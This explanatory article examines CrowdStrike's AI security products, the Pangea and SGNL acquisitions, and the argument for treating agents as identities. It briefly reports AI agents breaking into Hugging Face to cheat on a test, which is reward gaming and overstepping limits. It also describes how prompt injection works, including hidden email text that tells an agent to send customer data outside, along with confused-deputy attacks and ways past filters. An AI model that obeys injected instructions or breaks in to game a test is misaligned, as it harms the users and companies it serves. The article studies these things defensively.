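# George Kurtz on securing AI systems, AI agents as identities and the Pangea acquisition

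## Who George Kurtz is and what he says needs protecting

George Kurtz is the co-founder and chief executive of CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company whose products include tools for monitoring and restricting AI systems. Since September 2025 he has argued that the AI systems companies are installing give attackers a new target, and that companies need to monitor and restrict those systems much as they already monitor laptops and restrict employees' accounts.

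Kurtz studied accounting and entered security in 1993, when he joined the new security practice at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. There he did penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. He later co-wrote *Hacking Exposed*, a widely read book on how such break-ins work. According to CrowdStrike's *George Kurtz*, his official biography, he started the security firm Foundstone in October 1999 and joined the antivirus company McAfee when it bought Foundstone five years later. He became McAfee's worldwide chief technology officer, left in 2011, and founded CrowdStrike with Dmitri Alperovitch and Gregg Marston. The company released its main product, Falcon, in 2013 and went public in 2019. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted millions of Windows computers around the world, and Kurtz apologized publicly. The outage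 gives some idea of how widely companies had installed the software and how deeply it is embedded in their machines.

### What endpoint detection and response does

CrowdStrike became successful through endpoint detection and response (EDR). An endpoint is a device that runs software, such as a laptop or server. Traditional antivirus programs look for files already known to be malicious, so they miss attackers who use none. CyberDefenders' *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)*, a guide for security analysts, describes one such attack, in which antivirus would have found nothing but EDR raised an alert because of what the programs on the machine were doing.

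According to CrowdStrike's *What is EDR?*, software on each device records hundreds of kinds of events, such as a program starting, a driver loading, a change to the Windows registry, or a process reading memory or opening a network connection. The records go to CrowdStrike's cloud, where a database stores each event with its links to others, so an analyst can see which program started which.

The system detects attacks by looking for suspicious sequences of events. Word processors routinely open documents, and command shells routinely start up. But when a word processor starts a command shell that then contacts an unfamiliar server, the sequence suggests that the document is booby-trapped. CrowdStrike calls such patterns indicators of attack, and the system sends an alert when a sequence matches one. Analysts can also search the stored records, up to 90 days back.

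CrowdStrike can respond by cutting a suspect machine off from all network traffic except its link to CrowdStrike's cloud, and the machine stays cut off even after a restart. Analysts then work on it remotely. All of this assumes that some attackers will get past the first defenses, so a customer is paying for a good record of the attack and a quick way to stop it.

### AI for security, and security for AI

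In CrowdStrike's *The Dawn of the Agentic SOC*, a post of September 26, 2025, Kurtz distinguishes "AI for security" from "security for AI." "AI for security" means defenders using AI. He describes seven new CrowdStrike agents for jobs such as analyzing malware, and a future in which one human analyst directs many such agents. "Security for AI" means protecting the AI that everyone else adopts.

The same incident can support an argument for AI for security or for security for AI. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. In the keynote excerpted in CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), Kurtz concluded that the attackers had the most advanced AI and the defenders did not. That is an argument for AI for security, and he used it to introduce a set of AI models for defenders. His case for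 guarding prompts and governing agents belongs to security for AI.

The two overlap in one case, that of security agents, which protect a company but also need protection themselves. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list security agents among the cases they may study and note that these agents carry extra risk because security data is so sensitive.

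### An agent with a mailbox and a customer database

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. An AI application is any software built around such a model, such as a chatbot that answers questions about a company's holiday policy. The simplest applications return text and leave a person to act on it. An AI agent also has tools, so it can act itself. Booth and colleagues define agents by their ability to make decisions and act toward complex goals "with limited human supervision."

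A sales office might, for example, have an agent that reads incoming email, can open the customer database, and sends replies. A manager types, "Answer the customer who asked about her delivery." The agent's software passes this to the model, along with the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to open the mailbox, and the software opens it and adds the email to the model's input. The model then outputs a request for the customer's record, and the software adds that too. Finally, the model produces a reply and the software sends it. Each round adds more text to the same input, some of it written by people outside the company.

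The agent needs an identity to open the database. The definitions in NIST's *digital identity* are abstract (one is any set of attributes that singles out a subject in a given context), but one of them expressly covers "non-person entities." In everyday security work, an identity is an account or credential that carries access rights. The database checks which account is making the request (identification), whether the credential is genuine (authentication), and what that account may see (authorization).

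If the sales office let the agent use the manager's account and four hundred customer records were opened at three in the morning, nobody could tell from the log whether she or the agent had opened them. If the agent had its own account, a non-human identity, the log would record its actions separately, and the office could give it fewer rights than the manager has. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people while still linking each agent to the person it works for.

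The simplest way for customer data to leave this office involves no attacker. The manager asks the agent for forty customer records, then pastes them into a public chatbot to get help with a sales letter. This is data leakage, in which confidential information reaches an outside service that should not have it. Experienced people can make this mistake too. Grassley (2026), a letter from US senator Chuck Grassley, cites a Politico report that the acting director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT.

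Prompt injection is a deliberate attack. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls it direct when the attacker types the malicious instruction into the chat box. In the sales office, a temporary worker who isn't allowed to see payment details might tell the agent to ignore its rules and list those details. If the agent's account has access to them, the worker may get them even though the database would have refused the worker's own account.

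In the indirect form, the attacker never accesses the system directly. A stranger emails the office an ordinary-looking inquiry with a line of white text on a white background, which tells any software reading the message to look up the largest customers and send their details to an outside address. When the manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads the hidden line too and may carry out the instruction using its own valid access rights. She never sees the line, and the summary may look fine.

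Security specialists take both kinds of risk seriously. OWASP, a community project on software security, lists the ten most critical risks in applications built on language models. In the 2026 revision, which Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reproduces, prompt injection is first and disclosure of sensitive information is second.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts on 13 models. In one scenario, which is similar to the sales office example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of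 it.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures probably overstate what a stranger with an email address could do, since participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an attacker can send many emails and needs only one to work.

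### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Older software had a similar problem, which developers have largely solved. Websites use a language called SQL to query their databases. Attackers used to type SQL commands into ordinary form fields, and the database would run them. The solution was to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

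Language models offer no such separation, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model receives the company's rules, the manager's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and uses all of it only to predict the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection the way programmers cured SQL injection.

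Developers put tags around each piece of input to show whether it came from the company, the user or a tool, and they train models to give text from tools less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent those tags internally. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained classifiers to recognize the tag from the model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only from the difference in tags. But when given injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role it imitated rather than the role on its tag, which means the model represents an email that sounds like a user's command much as it represents a real command.

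Attacks also succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, Ye and colleagues found that 2 percent succeeded where measured confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

The weakness may come from current designs more than from language models as such. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the numerical representation of data, so that the model receives a word in an email as a different input from the same word in a command. Models with this change separated instructions from data better than standard ones, even without dedicated safety training. The change doesn't guarantee separation, though, and a company that installs an office agent today has to assume some hidden instructions will get through.

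### Kurtz's three claims

Kurtz's position comes down to three claims, and he has something to sell for each.

Kurtz says attackers can get in through prompts. "There's so many different attacks at the prompt layer," he said in an interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *At CrowdStrike Fal.con, CEO George Kurtz says AI can help...* (2025). The outlet discloses that its video arm was a paid media partner of the conference where he spoke, and says that sponsors have no editorial control. He was explaining why CrowdStrike had just agreed to buy Pangea, which sells protection against prompt injection. Going by the competition results and David C's analysis, he is right about the danger, but David C's argument gives reason to doubt that a product can remove it.

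He also claims that agents are identities, writing in his September 2025 post that they "have identities, workflows, access to resources and data," much as people do. For the sales office, this shifts the focus from what the stranger's email contains to what the agent's account may open. David C recommends a strict version of the idea, taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the customer database, which is safe but would also stop it from answering the customer about her delivery. In June, CrowdStrike (2026) announced its product for this, Continuous Identity for AI Agents, as a way to authorize every action an agent takes.

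Kurtz also claims that AI needs its own form of detection and response. In the keynote quoted in CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025* (2025), he said of a computer, "You have to understand what it did," and he thinks the same holds for an agent that interacts with data, other agents and outside tools. A year later, in SiliconANGLE's *CEO George Kurtz says the AI control plane is CrowdStrike’s next security frontier* (2026), he said that companies must first find their agents, because "you can't even find them." When CrowdStrike introduced Falcon Guardian, its product for AI detection and response, in September 2026, Kurtz said that his company had "pioneered EDR" and that AI "demands the same approach" (CrowdStrike, 2026).

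Kurtz said Falcon Guardian had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, within its first year. This is CrowdStrike's own figure, from his remarks on its quarterly results, which 24/7 Wall St. carried in November 2026.

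## The Pangea acquisition and the protection of prompts

Kurtz announced the Pangea deal on September 16, 2025, in his keynote at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference in Las Vegas. CrowdStrike's press release didn't include the price, but CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that put it at $260 million.

CrowdStrike completed the acquisition on September 26, 2025, ten days after the announcement, according to its annual report for the year to January 31, 2026. The payments listed in the report add up to a lower figure, $222.7 million. Of this, $212.1 million was cash, after subtracting the $9.4 million Pangea held, and $10.6 million was the value of awards that Pangea's employees had already earned. The total excludes awards that those employees will earn only by staying, which may explain much of the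 gap between the two prices.

CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million, about 6 percent of the price. It recorded $209.9 million as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can list, and attributed this mainly to Pangea's staff, growth in new markets and the expected benefits of combining the two businesses. This suggests that CrowdStrike was mostly paying for a team and a head start. The low technology figure is little evidence of how good Pangea's filters are, because such figures are normal in CrowdStrike's purchases (it was 8 percent for Onum, a data company it bought the same month).

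Oliver Friedrichs and Sourabh Satish founded Pangea in 2021 and had raised about $51 million, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike to Acquire Pangea to Launch AI Detection and Response (AIDR)* (2025). Kurtz said he had known Friedrichs for decades. CrowdStrike was already supplying Pangea with data on malicious files and web addresses when Pangea released its two main filters in February 2025 (Gamble, 2025, *Pangea Unveils Suite of AI Security Guardrails to Address LLM Software Risks*). AI Guard looks for confidential data and harmful content, and Prompt Guard looks for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules.

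### Kurtz's reasons for the purchase

Kurtz said in CrowdStrike's release (2025) that "each prompt becomes an entry point for the adversary." He added that with Pangea, customers could "confidently build, deploy, and scale AI without risk." In a September 26 post for CrowdStrike, he said the goal was to protect "every AI agent in the world." He also had a commercial reason. The day before the announcement, he told CrowdStrike's sales partners that securing AI would be a big part of their future growth, CRN reported.

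In a post announcing the deal, CrowdStrike (2025) also used some of the boldest language about it, promising to deliver "what no one else can." CrowdStrike's author page *Michael Sentonas* lists the post under Sentonas, another of the company's executives, rather than Kurtz.

Whether Kurtz is right that each prompt is an entry point depends on what "prompt" means. If it means what the user types, the claim misses indirect injection, such as the stranger's email to the sales office. If it means everything the model receives, he is close to right, since any text from outside could carry instructions. But how much an attacker gains depends on what the agent can do. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the attack surface grows well beyond any single user prompt as agents gain tools and data sources,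 and that decisions about memory and tool access can contain the damage or make it worse.

### Was it the industry's first?

CrowdStrike said the deal would produce "the industry's first complete AI Detection and Response (AIDR)." Pangea had launched a product under that name, Pangea AI Detection and Response, seven weeks earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Pangea launches AI Detection and Response to close gaps* (2025) described sensors in browsers, applications and cloud systems that fed a central engine, which applied the customer's policies and raised alerts. Pangea planned to make the product generally available on September 1.

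Prompt filters already existed. By May 2025, *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) had identified 13 security products for language models, including Lakera Guard and ProtectAI's LLM Guard. Larger companies were also entering the market. Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera on the same day that CrowdStrike announced its purchase of Pangea, and Palo Alto Networks had its own filter under the Protect AI name.

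CrowdStrike used "complete" to mean that it would combine Pangea's filters with its existing protection for devices, cloud systems and identities. This could be an advantage for a customer who already runs Falcon, but CrowdStrike chose the definition, and in September 2025 it was describing a plan. Sentonas wrote that the complete product would come after CrowdStrike had integrated Pangea's technology.

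### How a prompt filter works

Suppose the sales office uses AI Guard to protect its agent. When a stranger's email arrives, the office's software sends the text to AI Guard before it reaches the model. AI Guard runs the detectors the office has chosen for that step, then returns a report and, if it changed the text, a cleaned copy. The documentation for Pangea's *AI Guard* lists other points where an office could run the same kind of check, including the agent's plan, the details it passes to a tool, and the tool's output.

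According to its documentation, Pangea's *Prompt Guard* combines several methods to detect prompt injections. Simple rules catch well-known attacks, trained classifiers score the text, and other language models evaluate it. Separate detectors recognize harmless prompts to reduce false alarms. The result includes a confidence score from 0 to 1, and customers can add their own examples of good and bad prompts.

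The filter can block text or alter it. For example, it can remove a card number, encrypt the number into the same format so that a database will still accept it, or disable a malicious link. When the filter blocks text, it only returns a result of "blocked", and the office's programmers still have to write the application code that discards the email. Alternatively, the office can put the filter in a network gateway that all its AI traffic passes through, which requires no change to the application.

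Filters check the model's answers too. *AI Guard Malicious Prompt Detection Best Practices*, a guide for developers by Bruce McCorkendale of Pangea (2025), describes a filter that makes up to three checks. It examines the user's message alone, then compares the message with the application's standing instructions, and finally compares the answer with those instructions.

In one of his examples, a user asks a health assistant that has been told not to discuss insurance whether Blue Shield covers a colonoscopy. The question isn't malicious, so a filter that checks only the question would let it through, but one that also checks the assistant's instructions should block it. In another example, a property assistant that has been told not to give financial advice recommends investing in Seattle. The filter should catch that answer regardless of what the user asked.

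Pangea's "malicious prompt" detector also blocks off-topic questions from honest users, such as a patient's question about insurance. This helps companies keep their chatbots on topic, but blocking such questions is much easier than stopping a skilled attacker, and a single success rate could combine the two.

CrowdStrike sells the filters both for AI that a company builds, such as the office's agent, and for employees' use of outside tools. When a company builds the AI, its developers can place checks at every step and supply the standing instructions. When the manager pastes forty customer records into a public chatbot, the office controls neither the chatbot nor its instructions, so a check has to happen in her browser, on her laptop or on the network. There the filter can detect customer data and stop or redact it, or apply a rule that blocks public models altogether. It has less information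 for judging the chatbot's behavior, because it can't compare an answer with instructions it doesn't have.

Filters are probably most reliable against this kind of data leakage, because card numbers and passwords have recognizable formats and an employee who pastes them by mistake isn't trying to disguise them.

### What "up to 99 percent" means

In the September release, CrowdStrike claimed "up to 99 percent efficacy at sub-30ms latency" against prompt injection, jailbreaks and malicious content. According to a footnote, the figures come from internal benchmark tests on graphics processors. Sentonas repeated them in his post without the footnote. Neither the release nor the post defines efficacy or gives a false-alarm rate. Pangea had claimed "over 99% efficacy" in February, also without defining the term. CrowdStrike's wording changed 99 percent from a minimum to a maximum.

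The speed matters because an agent may need many checks to complete one task. But some of Prompt Guard's methods send text to large language models in the cloud, which usually takes much longer than 30 milliseconds. The fastest results probably come from a setup without those methods.

Two examples with invented numbers show why the definitions matter. In the first, the filter catches 99 percent of attacks, and an attacker sends 100 emails whose chances of getting through are independent. The chance that the filter stops all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. With 300 emails, that chance rises to about 95 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one email will probably block a near copy, and an attacker who learns from failures will improve. The model may also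 not follow an injection that gets past the filter.

In the second illustration, a company handles a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks. Its filter catches 99 of the attacks but also flags 1 percent of the harmless prompts. That produces about 10,000 false alarms and 99 true ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If the filter blocks flagged prompts automatically, it interrupts legitimate work about 10,000 times, and if it only sends alerts, someone has to review them.

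On the same traffic, a vendor could truthfully report 99.99 percent accuracy for a filter that let every prompt through, or a 100 percent detection rate for one that flagged every prompt, even though both filters would be worthless.

### What independent tests found

Some products do perform this badly in tests. In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, a comparison by the consultancy Wavestone, two products marked every prompt as malicious and another, LLM Guard, marked every prompt as harmless. The filters built into three cloud providers' services did better, scoring above 80 percent.

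Wavestone used the F1 score, which counts both kinds of mistake. It is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. Even this score depends heavily on what share of the test prompts are attacks. The filter in the second illustration would score 99 percent if half the prompts were attacks, but only about 2 percent on the million prompts described there.

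Results for the same tool can vary widely between tests. LLM Guard was one of the two best tools overall in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, yet it caught nothing in Wavestone's test. The first study could test only 7 of the 13 products it had identified because makers of proprietary ones did not take part, a problem that any buyer will face.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filter models on 1,445 prompts. The best model classified 85.3 percent of them correctly. Young called the difference in results between public benchmark prompts and new attacks a critical finding, which is a reason to ask what CrowdStrike's internal benchmark contained. These models screen for harmful content generally, so their accuracy isn't a direct estimate of how well Pangea's filter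 would detect prompt injections.

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that filters often flagged harmless requests to review computer code and missed some real attacks. Palo Alto Networks competes with CrowdStrike, but its findings are consistent with the other findings.

Determined people can get past the filters now on sale, according to a joint study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich. Vissers summarizes the study in *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* on behalf of a company that sells a different approach.

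### Can filtering solve the problem?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI both think prompt injection can't be stopped completely. David C of the Centre tells buyers to beware of anyone who claims to "stop" it, the word Pangea used in its publicity. His advice also conflicts with Kurtz's promise of AI "without risk." David C writes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

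Better filters may not be enough to stop prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on each other, and that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch them. To catch such an attack, a filter has to recognize a lie, often without the necessary context. An email asking for customer records might be fraudulent or might come from the office's own accountant, and the wording alone may not show which.

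TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" but that responding quickly to new attacks can keep reducing the risk.

### A filter as one layer

The best argument for Pangea's technology is that nobody has to rely on it alone. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) treats filters as one of several controls, and argues that their owners should focus more on fixing each new gap quickly than on having the best detector at any one moment. Antivirus companies have worked this way for decades, and CrowdStrike is well placed to do the same if it sees attacks across many customers.

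Pangea's own evidence supports layered defenses. In March 2025 it ran a public contest in which more than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts to trick a chatbot into revealing passcodes. About one attempt in ten succeeded where the chatbot's basic instructions were the only protection. Extra layers cut successes "by orders of magnitude," according to *Pangea Unveils Definitive Study on GenAI Vulnerabilities* (Gamble, 2025). Only one contestant completed all three rooms. Pangea designed the contest and sells the layers, so the size of the improvement needs outside confirmation, but it is plausible that the layers help.

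Layered protections also let fewer attacks through. If a filter misses 1 percent of injections and the model obeys 2 percent of those it receives, one attempt in 5,000 succeeds, provided the two failures are unrelated. They probably are related, because an email convincing enough to fool the filter is more likely to fool the model as well. More than one attempt in 5,000 would then succeed, but still fewer than with either protection alone.

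Other layers don't depend on recognizing an attack. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds the worker can give. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, the system can show the user what would be sent and ask for approval, or block it. In the sales office, a limit on how many customer records the agent may open would still apply if a stranger's email got past the filter and the model followed its instructions.

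## Treating AI agents as identities

Kurtz's claim that AI agents are identities matters because access rules, such as a limit on how many customer records an agent may open, apply to accounts.

Kurtz has changed how he compares agents with people since September 2025. In his Fal.Con keynote that month, excerpted by CRN, he said agents "look a lot like a human" and compared having one to "giving an intern full access to your network." In an interview reported in Tech Observer's *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz puts ‘agentic SOC’ at centre of AI security*, he said some customers were already giving agents employee numbers, and that protecting every agent would be a bigger business than protecting every PC.

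In January 2026 Kurtz said that agents' "superhuman speed and access" made "every agent a privileged identity that must be protected" (CrowdStrike (2026)). By September 1, 2026, agents were on companies' "payroll," according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*. Kurtz said that companies used to keep everybody out and now let agents in. A year earlier he had compared agents to an intern, a beginner with too much access, but he was now describing something closer to an insider threat.

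### The argument in four steps

Put together, Kurtz's remarks amount to this:

1. Agents act under credentials.
2. A company has to govern anything that acts under credentials as an identity.
3. Speed and broad access make agents privileged identities.
4. Companies should therefore replace standing privileges, which stay in force whether or not anyone is using them, with continuous authorization, which means deciding on each action when the agent attempts it.

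Agents often act under credentials that belong to someone else. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people commonly give agents their own passwords or run them under their own accounts on a laptop. CrowdStrike made the same point in September, writing that agents "effectively inherit the identity and credentials" of the people they act for (CrowdStrike (2026)). So when Kurtz says agents have an identity, he is describing what companies should set up more than what they now have.

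Few specialists would dispute that agents need to be governed as identities, and NIST agrees. However, the database can use an identity only to check which program is calling, not what that program has just read. The sales office's agent has the same identity before and after it opens the stranger's email, even if it behaves differently afterwards.

Calling every agent privileged is an exaggeration. Security specialists usually reserve the word for accounts that can do unusual damage, such as an administrator's. An agent that can only look up the holiday policy doesn't qualify, however fast it works. Speed matters once access is broad, because an agent that can open the whole customer database can copy it before anyone notices. NIST adds that agents with broad instructions try unexpected routes to a goal and may pick up forgotten credentials. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, was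 more careful than Kurtz, saying that agents have too many privileges "in most cases" (BizTech's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026)).

The case against standing privileges is good. Stevens (2026) points out in *Continuous AI agent identity becomes a 24/7 job at Fal.Con* that an agent can call a dozen tools in the time a person takes to read one email. A single check at login therefore has to cover many actions. With standing privileges, the sales office agent's account can open the database at three in the morning, when nobody has given it any work. Under continuous authorization, neither the agent nor a thief with its stolen credential would have access at that hour.

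How much a company gains depends on its rules, though. A rule that grants access whenever the manager's agent requests it has the same effect as a standing privilege. Continuous authorization also makes every action depend on the service that approves it. If that service fails, the agents either stop or continue unchecked, and customers who remember CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage will want to know which would happen.

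### What CrowdStrike bought and what it was shipping

On January 8, 2026, CrowdStrike announced an agreement to buy SGNL. SGNL's software sits between a company's identity provider, the system that holds accounts and checks logins, and the applications and cloud services that people and programs use. The announcement gave no price, but Kurtz told CNBC the deal was worth nearly $740 million, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike to buy identity startup SGNL for nearly $740M*. That is almost three times the reported price of Pangea. CrowdStrike cited a forecast from the research firm IDC that spending on identity security would grow from about $29 billion in 2025 to $56 billion by 2029.

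CrowdStrike's June product, Continuous Identity for AI Agents, is built on SGNL's technology. Elia Zaitsev, the chief technology officer, argued for it in the release, saying, "Authorize once and trust indefinitely is not a security model" (CrowdStrike). CrowdStrike followed on September 2 with the Agentic Identity Provider, which is meant to list every agent in one directory, give each an identity and obtain short-lived access for it (CrowdStrike (2026)).

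The order is odd, because the second product supplies something the first needs. In June CrowdStrike had already written that every agent "is assigned a cryptographically verifiable identity," though its accompanying post said only that every agent "should have" one (CrowdStrike). In September Scott Kriz, who co-founded SGNL and now runs this business at CrowdStrike, said that "you cannot continuously authorize an identity you were never able to establish." SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike gives AI agents an identity provider* (2026) describes the new product as filling a gap in the June one.

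In September 2026, customers could get only part of this. Falcon Guardian, which finds the agents, was generally available. Kriz told BizTech that another product, Falcon Privileged Access, had been using short-lived tokens for a while, first for Microsoft's Entra, with GitHub and Salesforce to follow in the next quarter. The June post didn't distinguish available features from those CrowdStrike expected to deliver as it integrated SGNL. SiliconANGLE reported that the Agentic Identity Provider had no release date. Fernando Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, wrote that CrowdStrike had presented it as "forthcoming rather than shipping" (Montenegro (2026), in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*).

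Competitors were already offering similar products. *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that Okta, a large identity provider, made its product for agents generally available in April 2026, and that Microsoft had one in preview.

### How the check works

The agent first needs an identity that other software can verify. CrowdStrike uses SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for giving cryptographic identities to running programs. An issuing service checks facts about the program, such as which machine it is running on, and gives the program a signed document that expires soon. The customer database can verify the signature. With an API key, a fixed string of characters that works like a password, the database could verify only that the caller had a copy of it.

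CrowdStrike's promise of identities that "cannot be spoofed or shared" is too strong as a general promise. NIST warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can present it, and recommends methods that make the sender prove they hold a matching secret key. Even with those methods, an attacker who controls the agent's machine can use the key on that machine.

When the agent tries to open a customer's record, the system checks what the manager may do, what the agent may do, and the current circumstances, such as the security of the manager's device. The agent can take only actions that both it and the manager are allowed to take, and the circumstances can rule out some of those.

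CrowdStrike also gives a newly found vulnerability and a change in someone's employment status as reasons to revoke access immediately. The agent working for the manager should therefore lose her access as soon as she resigns. Systems share these changes through another open standard, the Shared Signals Framework, so an application that doesn't act on the signals may leave a session open. Revoking access also can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

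### A read-write agent with a read-only user

In CrowdStrike's example, an agent that can read and write works for a user who can only read. The user's permissions are P = {read} and the agent's are A = {read, write}, so P ∩ A = {read}, and the agent can't change anything. If the same agent works for a user who can also write, it can read and write. A read-only agent stays read-only even when its user has more permissions.

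This rule stops the temporary worker's attack on the sales office because the agent can't see customers' payment details while it is working for that worker. The check happens outside the model, so unlike a prompt filter, it works however cleverly the worker phrases the request, even if nobody recognizes the request as an attack.

The rule requires the system to identify whom the agent is working for. An agent that runs overnight on a schedule may have no user, in which case only its own rights limit it. An agent in a group chat has several users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, lists agents that act for multiple users among the problems still to be solved. If the manager asks such an agent for a customer's payment details and it posts them in a chat that the temporary worker can read, the worker gets the details even though every check passed.

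### The confused deputy

The stranger's email is harder to deal with. Computer scientists call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority for them. The manager and the agent are both allowed to open the largest customers' records and send email, so P ∩ A contains every permission the stranger needs, and the check passes.

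The calculation leaves out the stranger's own rights. David C's strict rule would include them. If S is what the stranger may do, the agent would get P ∩ A ∩ S, which is empty here, so it couldn't do its job. A compromise would be to let the agent open only the sender's customer record while it handles an email. Someone impersonating a customer might still get that customer's record, but not the list of the largest customers.

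To apply such a rule, the access system needs information about where the text in the model's input came from. Booth and colleagues propose, as an idea to explore, tracking the sources of prompts and data so that access decisions can take them into account.

To counter this attack, CrowdStrike combines the identity check with its AI detection and response product, which inspects prompts for manipulation and can trigger revocation "before damage is done" (CrowdStrike). The identity check therefore stops the attack only if the product detects the injection in time. If it misses the injection, the agent acts on it with valid credentials, and if it detects the injection late, the harm may already be done, since an agent can open a few records and send an email in seconds.

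### Shared credentials and permitted steps

Suppose the office runs three agents, for mail, invoices and marketing, on a single API key. The key must have every permission any of them needs, so an attacker who takes over the marketing agent through prompt injection can also use the permissions meant for invoices. The log records all three agents under one account. If the office cancels the key to stop one agent, it stops them all.

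Separate identities solve this, as long as the office also withdraws the old key. Otherwise, any agent that Falcon Guardian missed will keep using it.

Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent that retrieves 200 records through separate, permitted queries and compiles them into a customer database that no single user may export. Forrester argues that checks on individual requests aren't designed to catch this. A check that counted records across queries could catch it, if someone had set a limit. In another of Forrester's examples, company policy allows one message per customer per day, but a customer gets five because five agents each follow the policy separately. Preventing this requires a count across all the agents, which is an argument for the kind of central directory that CrowdStrike wants to sell.

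### Chains of agents

Agents increasingly hand work to other agents. CrowdStrike says its system preserves the human's identity and permissions when this happens. That stops a temporary worker from getting more access through a chain of agents, but it may not be enough.

Suppose the manager and a database agent are both allowed to read and write, while the mail agent is only allowed to read but can pass tasks to the database agent. A malicious email persuades the mail agent to ask the database agent to change a customer's bank details. If the system allows only the rights shared by the manager and the database agent, the result is {read, write} and the change goes through. If it also counts the mail agent's rights, the result is {read} and the change fails. It is unclear from CrowdStrike's announcements which method its product uses.

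NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is meant to carry this information along the chain so that rights shrink with each handover. Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents has signed "Agent Cards," which describe an agent's abilities. Montenegro notes that a card proves who issued the description, but not that anyone authorized the agent to use those abilities for the task at hand.

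### Where agents differ from employees

Kurtz himself gave a good reason to doubt his comparison. In a September 2025 post for CrowdStrike, he wrote that machines "don't have accountability, don't feel consequences." He was explaining why people would stay in charge of automated security work, but the remark applies equally to an AI agent in a sales office.

A company that gives an intern access to its customer records relies on much more than access rules. The intern wants a good reference and doesn't want to be prosecuted, and would probably ask a colleague before sending the customer list to a stranger. An agent's training may lead it to refuse to send the list, but the company can't threaten it with dismissal. Access rules therefore have to prevent misuse that incentives and common sense help prevent among people. This difference weakens Kurtz's comparison but strengthens his conclusion,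 because an agent needs tighter limits than an intern in the same job. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly finds that only fragments of the way companies manage people work for agents.

Jennifer Johnson, CrowdStrike's chief marketing officer, has also moved away from the comparison. She asked whether companies should think of agents' identities as they do of human ones and said the answer, "of course, is no" (Stevens (2026), in *Agentic Identity Provider arrives at CrowdStrike Fal.Con*). She expects 90 agents for every employee, which is the company's own figure. Her position is compatible with Kurtz's if he means only that agents, like people, have accounts that somebody must manage.

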